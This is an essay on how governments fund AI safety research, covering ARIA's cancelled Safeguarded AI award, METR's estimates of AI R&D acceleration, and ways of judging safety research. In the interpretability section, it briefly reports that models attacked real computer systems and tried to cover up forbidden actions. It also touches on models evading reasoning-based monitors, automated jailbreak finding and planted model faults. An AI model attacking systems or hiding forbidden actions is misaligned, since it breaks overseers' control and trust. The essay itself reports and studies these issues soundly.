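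ARIA asked for proposals for the machine-learning organisation in April 2025 and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full bids (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2025). The notice for the £18 million award appeared on 27 June, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). Five months later, ARIA cancelled the award without choosing a winner.

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought companies would soon produce many of the abilities he needed "by default". He had told colleagues they would probably choose none of the bidders, but he had not considered simply stopping until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it.

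In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems such as power grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, faster progress had disproved the agency's hypothesis that companies might not make risky AI openly available. Companies had released powerful general-purpose models without waiting for gatekeepers. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, gave another reason in the revised plan of May 2026 (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*): a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She moved the £18 million to the tools, and the programme turned to cybersecurity.

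ARIA now pays teams to build security-critical software with proofs that a computer can check. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may choose to fund none of them (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*).

The original plan rested on a wrong forecast of what companies and governments would do. Unusually for a public technology bet, the technology arrived too early. The mistake cost little because ARIA had divided the machine-learning work into phases and cancelled it before the expensive one. The cancellation is not evidence against the mathematics, since nobody has tested whether a gatekeeper can safely run a power grid. But the new programme can show less about AI itself, because proving that an AI-written firewall is secure does not establish that the same AI would behave safely in another job.

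### How quickly the forecasts age

Three documents published within six weeks in late 2026 bear on the forecasts that a safety funder has to make.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) partly confirms Dalrymple's revised forecast. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Dalrymple had predicted less than a year earlier that companies would develop such abilities without being asked, and Anthropic had now done so, at least for software.

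The proofs cover particular properties, such as whether a program can crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus argue that a proof covers only its own model and specification, so deciding what to prove is now the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification and benefits if customers believe this, but the argument is sound, and it applies even more to a power grid than to a program.

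Anthropic's result also puts ARIA's new plan at risk, because a company has again begun to do what ARIA funds. Public money probably adds more where companies have less reason to spend, such as on independent attackers, shared tools and helping water or electricity companies adopt verified software.

In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed the timing of dangerous capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is also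 uncertain because the benchmark METR used gives only 1.4 across all developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning.

The difference is large for a funder. Suppose planners in mid-2024 extended the rate of progress they saw and expected some capability at the end of 2027. If progress doubled from November 2025, the capability would arrive around December 2026, with a third of the planned time left. It would arrive in about July 2027 at METR's lower figure and about July 2026 at its higher one.

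METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research. It agreed that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). If experts with inside access can't agree on whether models have already crossed a threshold, a grant officer will struggle to forecast when models will cross the next one.

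The last document, Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a change in research direction at Anthropic. The company's interpretability team had long tried to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, which proved difficult. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading that reasoning will miss more. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find out why.

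Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A government that awarded five-year grants in 2024 for complete explanations of neural networks would therefore have backed a goal that two leading company teams have since moved away from. That doesn't prove the goal was wrong, because the teams read each other's work and face the same pressure for quick results. One critic replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples.

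### Spreading the money or concentrating it

Griffin reports that the Alignment Project's first 60 grants average about £450,000 and cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. This variety spreads the risk, but the projects could still all fail for the same reason, as vaccines would if they shared a bad target. For example, they might all depend on future models resembling today's, or all finish too late.

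The case for concentrating funding is stronger in safety research than in most fields. Some projects are useless until all the parts work. Dalrymple wanted one organisation to do his machine learning work partly because its methods could help people misuse AI, and dozens of small teams could not easily provide the strict security it needed. Small grants also take time to award. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to make its first awards, and METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now makes as much progress in seven months as it once made in fourteen.

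Some people think there is very little time left for safety research. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. On that view, a government should stop funding slow research and fund whatever could be ready soon.

But a funder has to be quite sure that time is short before favoring quick projects. Suppose a quick project has a 10% chance of producing a useful safeguard within two years, and a slow one has a 40% chance within eight. Suppose also that a safeguard is useless once dangerous models arrive, and that they will not arrive in the first two years. If they have a 50% chance of arriving before the eight years are up, the slow project has a 20% chance of succeeding in time, twice the quick project's chance. The quick project is better only if that chance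 of arrival is above 75%. Company teams are also moving towards quick projects, so public money for slow ones is less likely to duplicate their work.

A wrong choice also does more harm when time is short, because there may be no second attempt. Five months after the notice for ARIA's £18 million award appeared, its director judged that the award would have been a mistake. A better way to concentrate money is to start many small projects, check them every few months, and quickly give much more to those that pass. ARIA now does something close to this with its eight-week cycles, though only within cybersecurity.

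Each checkpoint needs a test that the funder has fixed in advance. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a useful example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an automated system to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027 the system was to match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding jailbreaks. The company stated "moderate confidence" and, by its own account, met the goal on 6 October. A public funder could improve on this by asking researchers for a probability, so that it could check their calibration over many projects, and by having an outsider judge the result.

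A funder could also set a checkpoint for the whole programme. ARIA could have stated in 2024 that it would reconsider the machine-learning award if ordinary commercial models reached a certain level on METR's tests. Such a rule would need regular revision. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

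### How to judge safety research

Airlines could refuse to buy Concorde, and trials could show whether a vaccine worked. Safety research has no equivalent. Most of its results are free, and a year without a disaster may mean only that models were not yet capable of causing one. Counting papers measures how busy researchers are. Funders can still look for several kinds of evidence:

- **Use by developers.** It is a good sign if companies adopt a method that nobody pays them to use. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Companies may also adopt a method because it makes products more pleasant to use, and ignore one that would make a release slower.
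- **Replication.** Other researchers should get the same result, preferably on a different model. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a separate company rebuilt Anthropic's technique for tracing the steps inside a model. It chose a mechanism that researchers already understood, so it could compare the technique's answer with a known one.
- **Planted flaws.** One team can deliberately train a fault into a model and see whether another team's method finds it. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so failing this test is more informative than passing it.
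- **Resistance to attack.** Ammann points to an earlier DARPA programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by experts, even on a helicopter that could carry a crew. ARIA's attacking team applies the same test.

These tests suit tools better than theory. A proof about how learning systems behave may not be used for ten years, so a funder who required adoption within 18 months would not pay for it. A reasonable early test for theory is whether other researchers build on it, which is how Dalrymple planned to judge his theory grants.

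None of these tests can show whether the research would have happened without the grant. The Alignment Project could find out by keeping its reviewers' rankings of the 800 applications and comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, as Howell did for energy grants. With 60 grants, the comparison could detect only a large effect, but it could detect smaller ones as more rounds were added.
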